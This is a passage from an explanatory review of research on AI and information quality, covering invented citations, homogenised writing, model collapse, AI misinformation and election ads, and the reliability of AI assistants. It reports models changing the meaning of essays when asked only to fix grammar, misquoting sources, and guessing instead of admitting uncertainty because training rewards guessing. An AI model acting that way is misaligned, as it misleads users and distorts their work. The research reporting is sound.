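Careless speech differs from disinformation because nobody means to deceive. Wachter and colleagues also distinguish it from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth, because developers train models partly for accuracy. They worry less about any single answer than about what happens as people repeat slightly wrong or one-sided answers, publish them and use them to train new models, so that majority accounts gradually crowd out minority ones. They expect this harm to be hard to measure, and accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a given text is careless. Both problems make the broad claim hard to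 test.

Invented references are a kind of careless speech that is easy to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against databases of published work. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the researchers treated only the excess over that earlier rate as invented. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.21% and 0.39% of references in three of the four collections they studied, and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

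Most of the growth came from papers with a small proportion of unmatched references, rather than from a few fraudulent papers. This suggests that authors accepted an AI tool's suggestions without checking them all. Journals removed few of the invented references. When the researchers followed biology preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented references were still there. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) also summarises a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, which found a similar trend in biomedicine. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

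Fields and individual papers with more signs of AI writing also had more invented references. But an invented reference doesn't make the sentence it supports false, and an excess over a baseline can't show which references came from a model. Zhao and colleagues could detect a change affecting less than 1% of references only because they checked so many. Russell and colleagues found a similar pattern in newspapers, where fully AI-generated articles contained false or unsupported claims far more often than human-written ones. These narrower studies are better evidence for a loss of accuracy than the web-wide test is against one.

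### Why AI makes texts more alike

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one of the more likely ones. Unusual wordings and arguments therefore tend to appear less often in its output than in the human writing it was trained on. Wachter and colleagues describe a similar bias towards the account of a subject that appears most often in the training data.

The effect is stronger when many people use the same model. If a thousand residents each ask a friend for an argument against closing the pool, they will hear many different ones, but if they all ask the same model, most will get the same two or three. Each resident's letter to the council may be better than one written without help, but the letters together will contain fewer arguments.

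Experiments have found that people's work becomes more alike when they use a language model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. Padmakumar and He found that people wrote more similar essays when they used a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but also more similar to one another. In a study by Anderson and colleagues, people who used a language model to generate ideas felt more productive, but the group's ideas converged. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) adds that individual ChatGPT users produced more ideas, and attributes the convergence to the model proposing similar ideas to different people. Because each user benefits while the loss of variety falls on the group, users have little reason to stop.

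AI can also change what a text argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a rise of nearly 70% in essays that took no side. However, the experiment randomised access to the model, not how much people used it, and people with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write.

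Their second experiment avoids this weakness because it starts from finished essays. Eighty-six students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it a lot and in the same direction, whichever company had made the model. The models did this even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed this to say that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages.

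Similar changes appear outside the laboratory, although their causes are harder to isolate. An estimated 21% of the peer reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2026 were AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear or important. The choice of sources may also be narrowing. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference named a real scientist, that scientist had on average 69% more publications than scientists named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also tended to name prominent researchers.

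These results seem to conflict with the lack of a clear change in style across the web. The way Dolezal and colleagues measured style probably explains some of the difference. They calculated what share of three-character sequences two texts have in common ("the pool" contains "the", "he " and "e p", among others). That share depends heavily on the subject and length of the texts, and only slightly on tone or sentence structure. More sensitive measures do find convergence. Software can often guess a writer's native language from the traces it leaves in their English, and *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that these traces have weakened in research abstracts since language models arrived. The traces weakened much further when the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract, which the paper calls an upper bound because real authors use AI more selectively.

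### When AI rewriting makes news more varied

Whether AI text narrows a body of writing also depends on how varied that writing already was. Johansen and Baumann simulated this with their collection of 104,761 Danish online news articles from 2022, sorted into 9,267 topics. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles in each topic with AI versions. In the main simulation, a model rewrote another article on the same topic in the style of the outlet whose article was being replaced.

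The human-written articles on a topic were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.838, partly because many outlets reuse copy from Ritzau, the national news agency. Coverage became more varied when the model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote half of the articles, with similarity falling to 0.809. Removing the articles that relied on agency copy left a more diverse collection, with an average similarity of 0.762. The same kind of rewriting raised similarity in this collection by 0.019 to 0.044, depending on the model and the share of articles replaced.

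Both results can come from a model rewriting articles in its standard style. This adds variety when the original is an agency report surrounded by twenty near-copies, but reduces it when the articles already differ, because the model's style replaces something more distinctive. The gain in variety also depended on the instructions. The main prompt told the model to make the article different. Dropping that request removed roughly half of the gain, and telling the model to edit as little as possible removed nearly all of it.

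The settings that increased variety most also tended to lose the most information. If one of two reports on the swimming pool omits the treasurer's name, for example, the reports become less similar and score higher on a measure of semantic diversity. For 1,700 agency articles, the researchers compared DeepSeek's version with the one a journalist had written for the same outlet. The model left out 25.4% of the names of people, places, organisations and the like, compared with 11.8% for the journalist.

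The gain in variety may also shrink with repetition. In one simulation, the model replaced half of the articles in each of three rounds and could copy its own earlier work. Similarity fell to 0.809 in the first round but rose back to 0.821 by the third, as more of the articles surrounding each AI article were also written by AI. Real outlets might do better or worse, because they choose which stories to copy, whereas the simulation picked them at random.

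### How a model trained on AI text loses rare cases

AI-written text could become less varied with each generation of models if new models learn from text that older models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, and in late collapse its output barely resembles the original data and often varies far less.

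Rare cases disappear first because of random sampling. Suppose that 1,000 articles describe a disease, and just one of them mentions a rare complication. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new articles, choosing topics at random in the same proportions. On average, one of them will mention the complication, but the chance that none does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on the new articles has no examples of the complication, so it can't write about it, and neither can any later model trained only on its predecessor's articles.

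The table gives the chance that a subject has vanished after repeated rounds, depending on how many of the original 1,000 articles covered it.

| Original articles on the subject | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

This happens even though every model copies the proportions perfectly. Real models add errors because they can't represent every pattern and their training is imperfect. Favouring likely words speeds up the loss.

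Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the process with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained the first model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained a second model on that, and so on. Later models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. They produced more of the sequences that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the second model wrote about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the sixth wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the deterioration was minor.

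### Does keeping human text prevent collapse?

Older text generally stays on the web when new AI models are released. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore tested whether keeping old data affects how models perform when they are trained on AI text. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories, either replacing the training data with each model's output or adding that output to the original data and all earlier output. Performance got worse with replacement, but stayed level or improved when the data accumulated. Dataset size explained only part of the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of only AI text also got worse, though more slowly than with replacement.

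A simple mathematical model shows why. Let E be the error of the first model in a series of linear regressions, each fitted to data from the ones before. After n rounds:

error with replacement = n × E

error with accumulation ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by ten and accumulation by at most 1.55. Accumulation never multiplies it by more than 1.65, however many rounds follow, because the growing pile dilutes each new model's mistakes. In the disease example, the one original article about the complication stays in the pile, so a later model can still learn from it, though after ten rounds it may be one article among 11,000.

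Being one in 11,000 is still a loss, and the experiments show signs of it. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces. The language experiment was a weak test of rare cases because its "real" stories came from OpenAI models and used a young child's vocabulary.

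Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that in the regression setting they studied, as little as 1% of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' more optimistic result, because error can stay below a ceiling and still never fall below some floor. The two teams also used "collapse" for different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the word in 28 papers. In one case, two teams disagreed about whether the same graph, on which error doubled and then levelled off, showed collapse, because one focused on the rise and the other on the levelling off.

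Schaeffer, who was also a lead author on the accumulation study, and his colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely. They expect models to lose some rare material but say it is unclear how much or how fast. They calculate that, even with pure replacement, a dataset as large as the public web would take trillions of rounds to lose all its variety. But a rare fact can disappear much sooner. In the disease example, a fact that appears only once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, whether the collection holds 1,000 articles or a billion, as long as the model writes as many articles as it read.

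Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, in a single round of training, mixing in AI paraphrases of human text could improve a model considerably, while textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch often made it worse, even alongside a large share of human text. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who argue that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that each round may need fresh human data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, which is a stricter standard than a ceiling on error. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still listed findings both that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse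 and that enough real data keeps training stable.

Researchers broadly agree that models trained only on their predecessors' output deteriorate, and that keeping plenty of human text in the training data prevents the worst deterioration. They disagree about how much models still lose, especially of rare material, when trained on a mixture of human and AI text. Human text is still plentiful, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about a quarter of web pages in August 2026, and developers have archives from before ChatGPT. But those archives don't cover later events, so for these, models depend on people continuing to publish what they find out. Economists have modelled how knowledge could be lost if people stop. AI text is also most common on the web's least-linked sites, many of which belong to small businesses and local organisations. If those sites hold facts that appear nowhere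 else, the loss of rare material could start there.

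## How much misinformation is made with AI, and what does it do to people who see it?

Making a convincing fake photograph used to take skill and time, but an image generator can now do it from a one-sentence prompt. Many people therefore expected generative AI to flood the public with falsehoods. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported that the technology was likely to make misinformation "more abundant and more compelling". It also repeated estimates that AI-generated content could soon make up 99% or more of the information on the internet. Visokay and colleagues estimated the AI-generated share for August 2026 at about a quarter of web pages.

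In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier replied that such fears were overblown. They argued that misinformation is limited by how much of it people want and how much attention they have, so making it cheaper to produce changes little.

### Does cheaper production lead to more exposure?

Simon and colleagues argue that extra supply can raise consumption only if misinformation is scarce or people want more than they can find. They see no sign of either. False stories were already plentiful, cheap to make and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users, who tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, consumed most of them. They care more about the broad story than its details, so an old falsehood serves them about as well as a new one. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but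 more popular in corrupt ones, which also suggests that demand, more than supply, determines how much people consume.

People's attention is also limited, so an increase in false posts does not necessarily mean that people see more of them. Suppose a social media feed shows a reader 200 items a day, two of them false, from a pool of a million posts of which 10,000 are false. AI then increases the number of false posts tenfold, to 100,000, but she still sees only 200 items a day. If the feed picked posts at random, about 18 of those items would now be false, because false posts make up 9.2% of the larger pool. But real feeds rank posts using signals such as which accounts she follows and what she has liked before. If nearly all the new false posts ranked too low to appear in her feed, she would still see about two a day.

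The dispute therefore depends on what the extra posts compete with. If they compete mainly with older falsehoods for the same readers, a new fake displaces another fake in the feed. However, feeds favour the few posts that attract the most engagement, and nobody knows in advance which those will be. If each fake has the same small chance of spreading widely, ten times as many fakes will produce about ten times as many that do, and some of those will displace true posts. Simon and colleagues give reasons to expect that new fakes will mainly displace old ones, but their article reviews earlier research and doesn't test this.

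They make a similar argument about quality. Photoshop has long let people produce convincing fake images, and fact-checkers struggle more with real pictures taken out of context than with fakes. AI can also make reliable journalism more appealing. Because people see far more reliable content than misinformation, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for AI to favour misinformation overall.

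That range follows from the proportions of true and false items. If the reader above becomes one percentage point more likely to believe each of her 198 true items, she gains 1.98 true beliefs a day. To gain as many false beliefs, she would have to become 99 points more likely to believe each of her two false items. If ten of the 200 items were false, 19 points would be enough. But the calculation weights all beliefs equally, and one false belief about a cancer treatment can do more harm than many true beliefs about football do good. It also describes an average reader, while the people who consume most of the misinformation see a very different mixture.

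Simon and colleagues point out that AI doesn't make it cheaper to reach people with messages tailored to them, and that tailored political advertising had shown small effects at best. They were writing about advertisements and posts, not persuasion in conversation with a chatbot. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI could do more harm elsewhere.

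### AI's share of flagged posts on X

Much of the newer evidence comes from Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social media platform X. Users write notes explaining why a post is misleading, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if people with different viewpoints agree it is helpful.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that had received at least one helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to identify notes that described the post as containing AI-generated text, images, audio or video. It found such notes on 6,024 posts, or 7.3%. The model also labelled each post's topic, tone, believability and potential for harm. Three people checked samples of the labels by comparing pairs of posts, and agreed with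 the model in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the label.

The AI-generated posts were more often about entertainment than the other posts (about 19%, compared with 10%) and less often about health (4%, compared with 11%). Politics was the most common topic in both groups. The model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as low in believability, compared with 61.5% of the others. It also rated a larger share of the AI-generated posts as low in potential harm.

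AI-generated posts received 40% more views on average than the others, so they made up 7.3% of posts but about 10% of views. Part of the gap reflects other differences between the two groups, such as topic, use of video and account size. After adjusting for these, Drolsbach and colleagues still found that AI-generated posts received 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tracked images and videos on X until January 2026 and compared AI-generated ones with two older kinds of visual misinformation. Edited media are real pictures or footage that someone has digitally altered. Miscaptioned media are genuine but presented in a misleading context, such as footage of an old flood posted as if it were today's. The researchers sorted about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts using keywords and Gemma 3. When they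 checked 600 pairs by hand, 87% to 95% of the labels were right, depending on the category.

A post counted as viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for its month, with images and videos ranked separately. The virality ratio is a category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts. A ratio of 1.56 means that the category was 56% more common among viral posts than among all posts.

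| Category | Share of flagged images | Viral ratio, images | Share of flagged videos | Viral ratio, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

Together, AI-generated images and videos make up about 14% of these pairs, roughly double the 7.3% in the other study. Chrysidis and colleagues left out posts without images or video, which explains some of the difference. Doing the same with Drolsbach and colleagues' data would raise the share there to about 9%. The Chrysidis data also cover a later period, which probably explains much of the rest. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the volume of AI-generated media rose steadily, with jumps after companies released new tools such as the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. They also included notes that other users had not rated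 helpful.

The evidence gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Most flagged images and videos are still genuine material with a false caption, which costs almost nothing to produce and needs no AI. This fits Simon and colleagues' view that production costs were never the main obstacle to misinformation. But the AI share is growing, and AI posts are overrepresented among viral posts, so X's ranking does not seem to be limiting their reach.

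AI-generated posts attracted relatively more likes, while miscaptioned posts attracted relatively more replies and reposts. Together with the AI posts' lighter subjects and low believability, this suggests that many people enjoy AI fakes as entertainment, a source of demand that Simon and colleagues didn't discuss. If so, new tools can increase the consumption of false images without anyone wanting more false beliefs, and perhaps without giving people many.

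Neither study measures whether people now see more misinformation in total. If someone who would once have posted an old flood video now generates one with AI, AI's share of misinformation rises but people see the same amount of it. Counting notes over time wouldn't measure the total either, because the number of notes also depends on how many volunteers write them.

### What flagged posts leave out

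Volunteers don't add notes to fakes that fool them, so counting posts with notes understates AI's share of misleading posts if volunteers miss AI-generated ones more often than others. Suppose that X carries 1,000 misleading AI-generated posts and 9,000 other misleading posts, and that volunteers flag 10% of the AI-generated ones and 20% of the others. The flagged sample then contains 100 AI-generated posts and 1,800 others, so AI's share appears to be 5.3% when it is really 10%. The fakes that volunteers miss are also likely to be the most convincing ones, which may partly explain the low believability of flagged AI posts.

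This problem may be getting worse. Chrysidis and colleagues tested AI-image detection software on pictures from X and found that it became less accurate as image generators improved. If human volunteers also find newer images harder to recognise, AI's share of flagged posts could level off or fall even as its share of all misinformation grows.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Among posts on which someone had written a note, about 36% of those with AI-generated videos received a note that other users agreed on, compared with about 30% of those with miscaptioned or edited videos. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws in AI-generated media make notes about it easier to verify. A sample limited to helpful notes, like that of Drolsbach and colleagues, will therefore contain a larger share of AI-generated posts than a sample of all the posts that volunteers question.

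Selection could also explain some of the extra virality. AI-generated posts tend to come from accounts with fewer followers, and those with images or video take longer to get their first note (a median of 11.3 hours for videos, against 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos). If volunteers notice posts from small accounts only after they have spread widely, AI-generated posts that don't spread will be missing from the data. The rest will look unusually viral, even if the average AI-generated post attracts no more attention than any other. Adjusting for follower numbers doesn't remove this bias, because the unnoticed posts were never in the sample.

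AI-written misinformation is even harder to count. In Drolsbach and colleagues' sample, 87% of the AI-generated posts contained images or video, compared with 70% of the others. A volunteer can point to an extra finger in a photograph, but a fluent paragraph usually has no such visible sign of AI use. So the 7.3% is mostly an estimate for pictures and video on one platform, and a poor guide to how often people use language models to write false claims.

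Fact-checkers can look across several platforms, but they choose what to examine for their own reasons. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, covers 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. They include videos, fake audio, images and false statements from chatbots. People in Britain saw them tens of millions of times. The analysts judged that 94 (84%) gave a substantially false or misleading impression and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

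They then used a model of how misinformation causes harm to assess what each item might lead to. They judged that 46 items (41%) had substantial potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as violent unrest, financial fraud or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential. The 41% is not an estimate of how much AI-generated misinformation is dangerous, because the analysts selected the examples and Full Fact says the collection is not exhaustive.

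The report also opens by claiming that more people in Britain are exposed to more of this material than ever before. That is plausible, given how recent the technology is, but a single collection of 112 items can't show a trend. Tens of millions of views also don't show how many people were affected. Fifty million views would average about one per British adult over fifteen months, but some people would have seen several of the items and many would have seen none.

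### Do people believe what they see?

*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments in which a total of 1,223 participants read a misleading article written by AI. The article influenced their reasoning regardless of whether the researchers said a person or an AI had written it, and a disclaimer made no difference.

This result supports part of each side's case. AI can write misinformation that changes how people reason, so it is not harmless. But readers reacted to what the article said, not to its supposed author, which gives no reason to expect AI-written falsehoods to be more dangerous than equally good human ones. The researchers also showed the article to every participant, which removed the obstacle that Simon and colleagues consider most important. On a social media feed, most of those people might have scrolled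 past it or never come across it.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

Election advertising removes much of that obstacle, because a campaign can pay to put its message in front of voters. Simon and Altay's *Generative AI and elections* extended the earlier argument to voting and advised people to worry more about humans than about AI. The 2024 American elections seemed to support this view. The American Prospect (2026) reported that officials and technology companies had prepared for an "AI apocalypse" that did not arrive. Even the fake phone call in which President Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire to wait until November to vote had limited impact. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found that most deceivers in 2024 still relied on older methods, such as staged or misrepresented images.

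Campaigns spent far more on ads made with AI in the November 2026 midterms than in the 2024 election cycle. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), by the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, listed at least 164 ads that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI by early September. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the group raised its count in October to 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The group called its figure "almost certainly" too low, because AI use is hard to detect. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the ads.

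Spending is a better guide to exposure than the number of ads, because campaigns spend money to reach viewers. But it is a poor guide to misinformation, because the total includes any ad that AI "enhanced", whether or not it misled anyone. The increase is also huge largely because campaigns had spent so little in 2024.

Some ads are hard to classify even after you watch them. In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a fabricated video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading his own posts from X. The posts were real, as PolitiFact notes, so a fact-check of the words alone would pass the video. But Talarico had never read them on camera. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told KEYT, a Californian television station, that seeing a candidate read such posts "lands differently" and that one could reasonably call the video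 deceptive.

More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute this to a patchwork of state laws. No federal law governs the use of AI in elections, and *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that undisclosed ads ran despite the state rules. Viewers may also miss a disclosure when there is one. The Talarico video had one in small, faint type in a corner of the screen, and Farid said he had missed it on first viewing.

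There is little sign that all this deceived many voters. In late October, researchers at Harvard University's Ash Center reported "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters". Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, quotes this finding to correct his own earlier fears about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people). Journalists, researchers and rival campaigns were all looking for such stories, so the lack of one is evidence against the most dramatic predictions. It is weaker evidence against smaller effects, because a fake that shifted a few thousand opinions might never become a story. The report also appeared before the final days of the campaign.

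The election results are weaker evidence. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that Talarico won his race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republicans, whose allies made most of the AI ads, also suffered heavy losses. But without this material, Talarico might have won by more and Republicans might have lost by more.

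The ads could even have harmed the campaigns that paid for them. FiftyPlusOne, a polling site, points to growing evidence of such a backlash. In a May 2026 survey by Siena University and *The New York Times*, 35% of registered voters called AI mostly bad and 16% mostly good. But we can't predict from someone's general dislike of AI how they will react to a particular ad, especially when most of the ads include no mention that AI made them.

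### The liar's dividend

People who know about AI fakes may also start to doubt what is real. The American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the way dishonest people benefit from this doubt, by dismissing true evidence against them as fake. This excuse becomes more plausible as people hear more about deepfakes.

An example with invented numbers shows why even a careful person might accept it. Suppose that 100 of a country's 1,000 councillors take bribes, and that 50 of them are caught on video. If faking a video is difficult, perhaps only 1% of the 900 honest councillors appear in fake bribery videos. That makes nine fake videos and 50 real ones, so a viewer who sees a councillor take a bribe can be 85% sure that it happened. If faking becomes so easy that 10% of the honest councillors appear in fakes, there are 90 fake videos, and the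 same viewer can be only 36% sure. The fakes make the real videos much less convincing, which benefits every corrupt councillor.

Simon and colleagues doubt that AI adds much to the problem of people dismissing real evidence as fake. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about groping women, years before generative AI tools were in general use. They think whether a denial works depends less on the technology than on people's party loyalties and how much they already trust the person making it.

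Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested such denials in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling the story misinformation won a politician more support across party lines than staying silent or apologising. The denials worked mainly against written reports and had little effect when people could watch a video of the scandal. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

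The failure against video is reassuring, but it may not last. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, when viewers had good reason to treat a recording as proof. Their situation was closer to the councillor example with nine fakes than to the one with 90. Repeating the experiment with viewers who have since seen many AI-generated videos would show whether video still has this advantage.

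### Does awareness of fakes weaken trust in real news?

General distrust could do harm even if no politician exploits it. Of Full Fact's items, 84% were substantially misleading, and Full Fact counts these as giving the public more reason to distrust information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that American election officials regard public trust as their most valuable asset and fear that AI-generated content will erode it, whether or not voters believe particular fakes.

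*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. The newspaper randomly assigned some of its readers to an exercise that showed how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. The exercise raised their concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news by 0.1 standard deviations. Their trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself also fell.

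Yet their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% just after the exercise, and after five months 1.1% more of them were still subscribers. This small difference in subscribers meant about a third fewer cancellations, because roughly three in every 100 readers would otherwise have cancelled and the exercise kept one of them.

People can trust a newspaper less and still use it more, because they choose between sources. Suppose a newspaper checks every bribery video it receives, publishes all the real ones and rejects 95% of the fakes. When fakes are rare, 99% of the videos it publishes are real, compared with 85% of those circulating online. When fakes are common, those shares fall to 92% and 36%. Readers are right to trust the newspaper slightly less, but its advantage over unchecked videos has grown from 14 percentage points to 56, so a subscription is worth more. Campante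 and colleagues explain their results with a model of this kind.

The benefit depends on readers already knowing which source is reliable. The participants were readers of a well-regarded, established newspaper, and many of them paid for it. A new local website can be just as careful but have no way to prove it, and people who distrust every news organisation have no source to rely on when their doubts increase. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fear of AI fakes helps journalism as a whole.

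Other experiments tested whether warnings help people tell true from false, and several found that they mostly make people more suspicious. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, told some participants about deepfakes and then showed them clips of politicians. The information made participants more likely to call videos fake, including real ones, and didn't improve their ability to spot manipulated ones.

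Warnings about misinformation in general can have the same side effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues report experiments on fact-checks, tips for spotting false news and news coverage of misinformation, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims but also made true claims seem less credible.

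This side effect matters because most people see so little misinformation. If a reader's daily feed contains 198 true items and two false ones, a warning that makes her five percentage points less likely to believe any item will lead her to believe about ten fewer true items a day, but only one fewer false item every ten days. By a simple count of beliefs, a warning would do more good than harm only if it reduced her belief in each false item more than 99 times as much as her belief in each true one. If half her feed were false, the warning would only have to reduce belief in false items more than in true ones.

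Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered people's belief in it and their willingness to share it, whether or not it was true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision. A law requiring labels on every use of AI could therefore make readers doubt accurate articles that journalists had only used AI to edit.

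Correcting a specific falsehood seems to work better than a general warning. In the two experiments with a misleading AI-written article, some participants first received a warning about AI-generated information. The warning lowered their trust in such information overall but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A correction that addressed the article's content did reduce its influence, although only the warning and the correction together removed it completely. Corrections take more work than warnings because someone must find and check each falsehood, a job that some people now give to AI assistants.

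## How reliable are AI assistants as a source of information?

People who ask an AI assistant to check a claim usually can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right. But in BBC research released alongside BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Published failure rates for these assistants range from 11% to 90%, mainly because researchers ask different questions and count different things as failures. Few tests compare assistants with what people would have found otherwise, and the results of those that do are more favourable to assistants than the headline failure rates suggest.

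### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant with web access typically turns the question into one or more searches, selects some of the pages that come back, and writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can draw on several related searches that the user never sees, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The sources of a summary can therefore differ from the links below it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that about 30% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

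Each step can go wrong. The search may return an old page, or the assistant may rely on what its model learned in training, which ended months earlier. When a BBC journalist asked Microsoft's Copilot about bird flu, it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. When selecting sources, an assistant may choose an unsuitable one. Asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Google's Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as fact.

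Even with a good source, an AI assistant can change the meaning as it writes. Gemini described American tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Of 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, such as altered wording or the wrong speaker.

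Assistants also tend to answer when they should say that nobody knows. BBC/EBU cite OpenAI researchers who argue that this happens because training and testing reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that sometimes declines to answer. Developers could change this by penalising wrong answers more than "I don't know".

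### Data voids and planted text

A data void is a topic on which few reliable sources exist, so unreliable ones dominate search results. Suppose a rumour spreads that the town's swimming pool is closing because of asbestos. For the first few days, the only pages that mention asbestos are a copycat news site and some angry posts. An assistant that summarises them faithfully will still give a wrong answer. A week later, the local paper reports that surveyors found no asbestos, and the assistant then answers the same question correctly.

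NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, blames some of the errors in its own tests of chatbots on data voids, which it described as places "where only the malign actors offer information" (Euronews, 2025). A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, reported by NPR, provides some independent support for this. It found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data.

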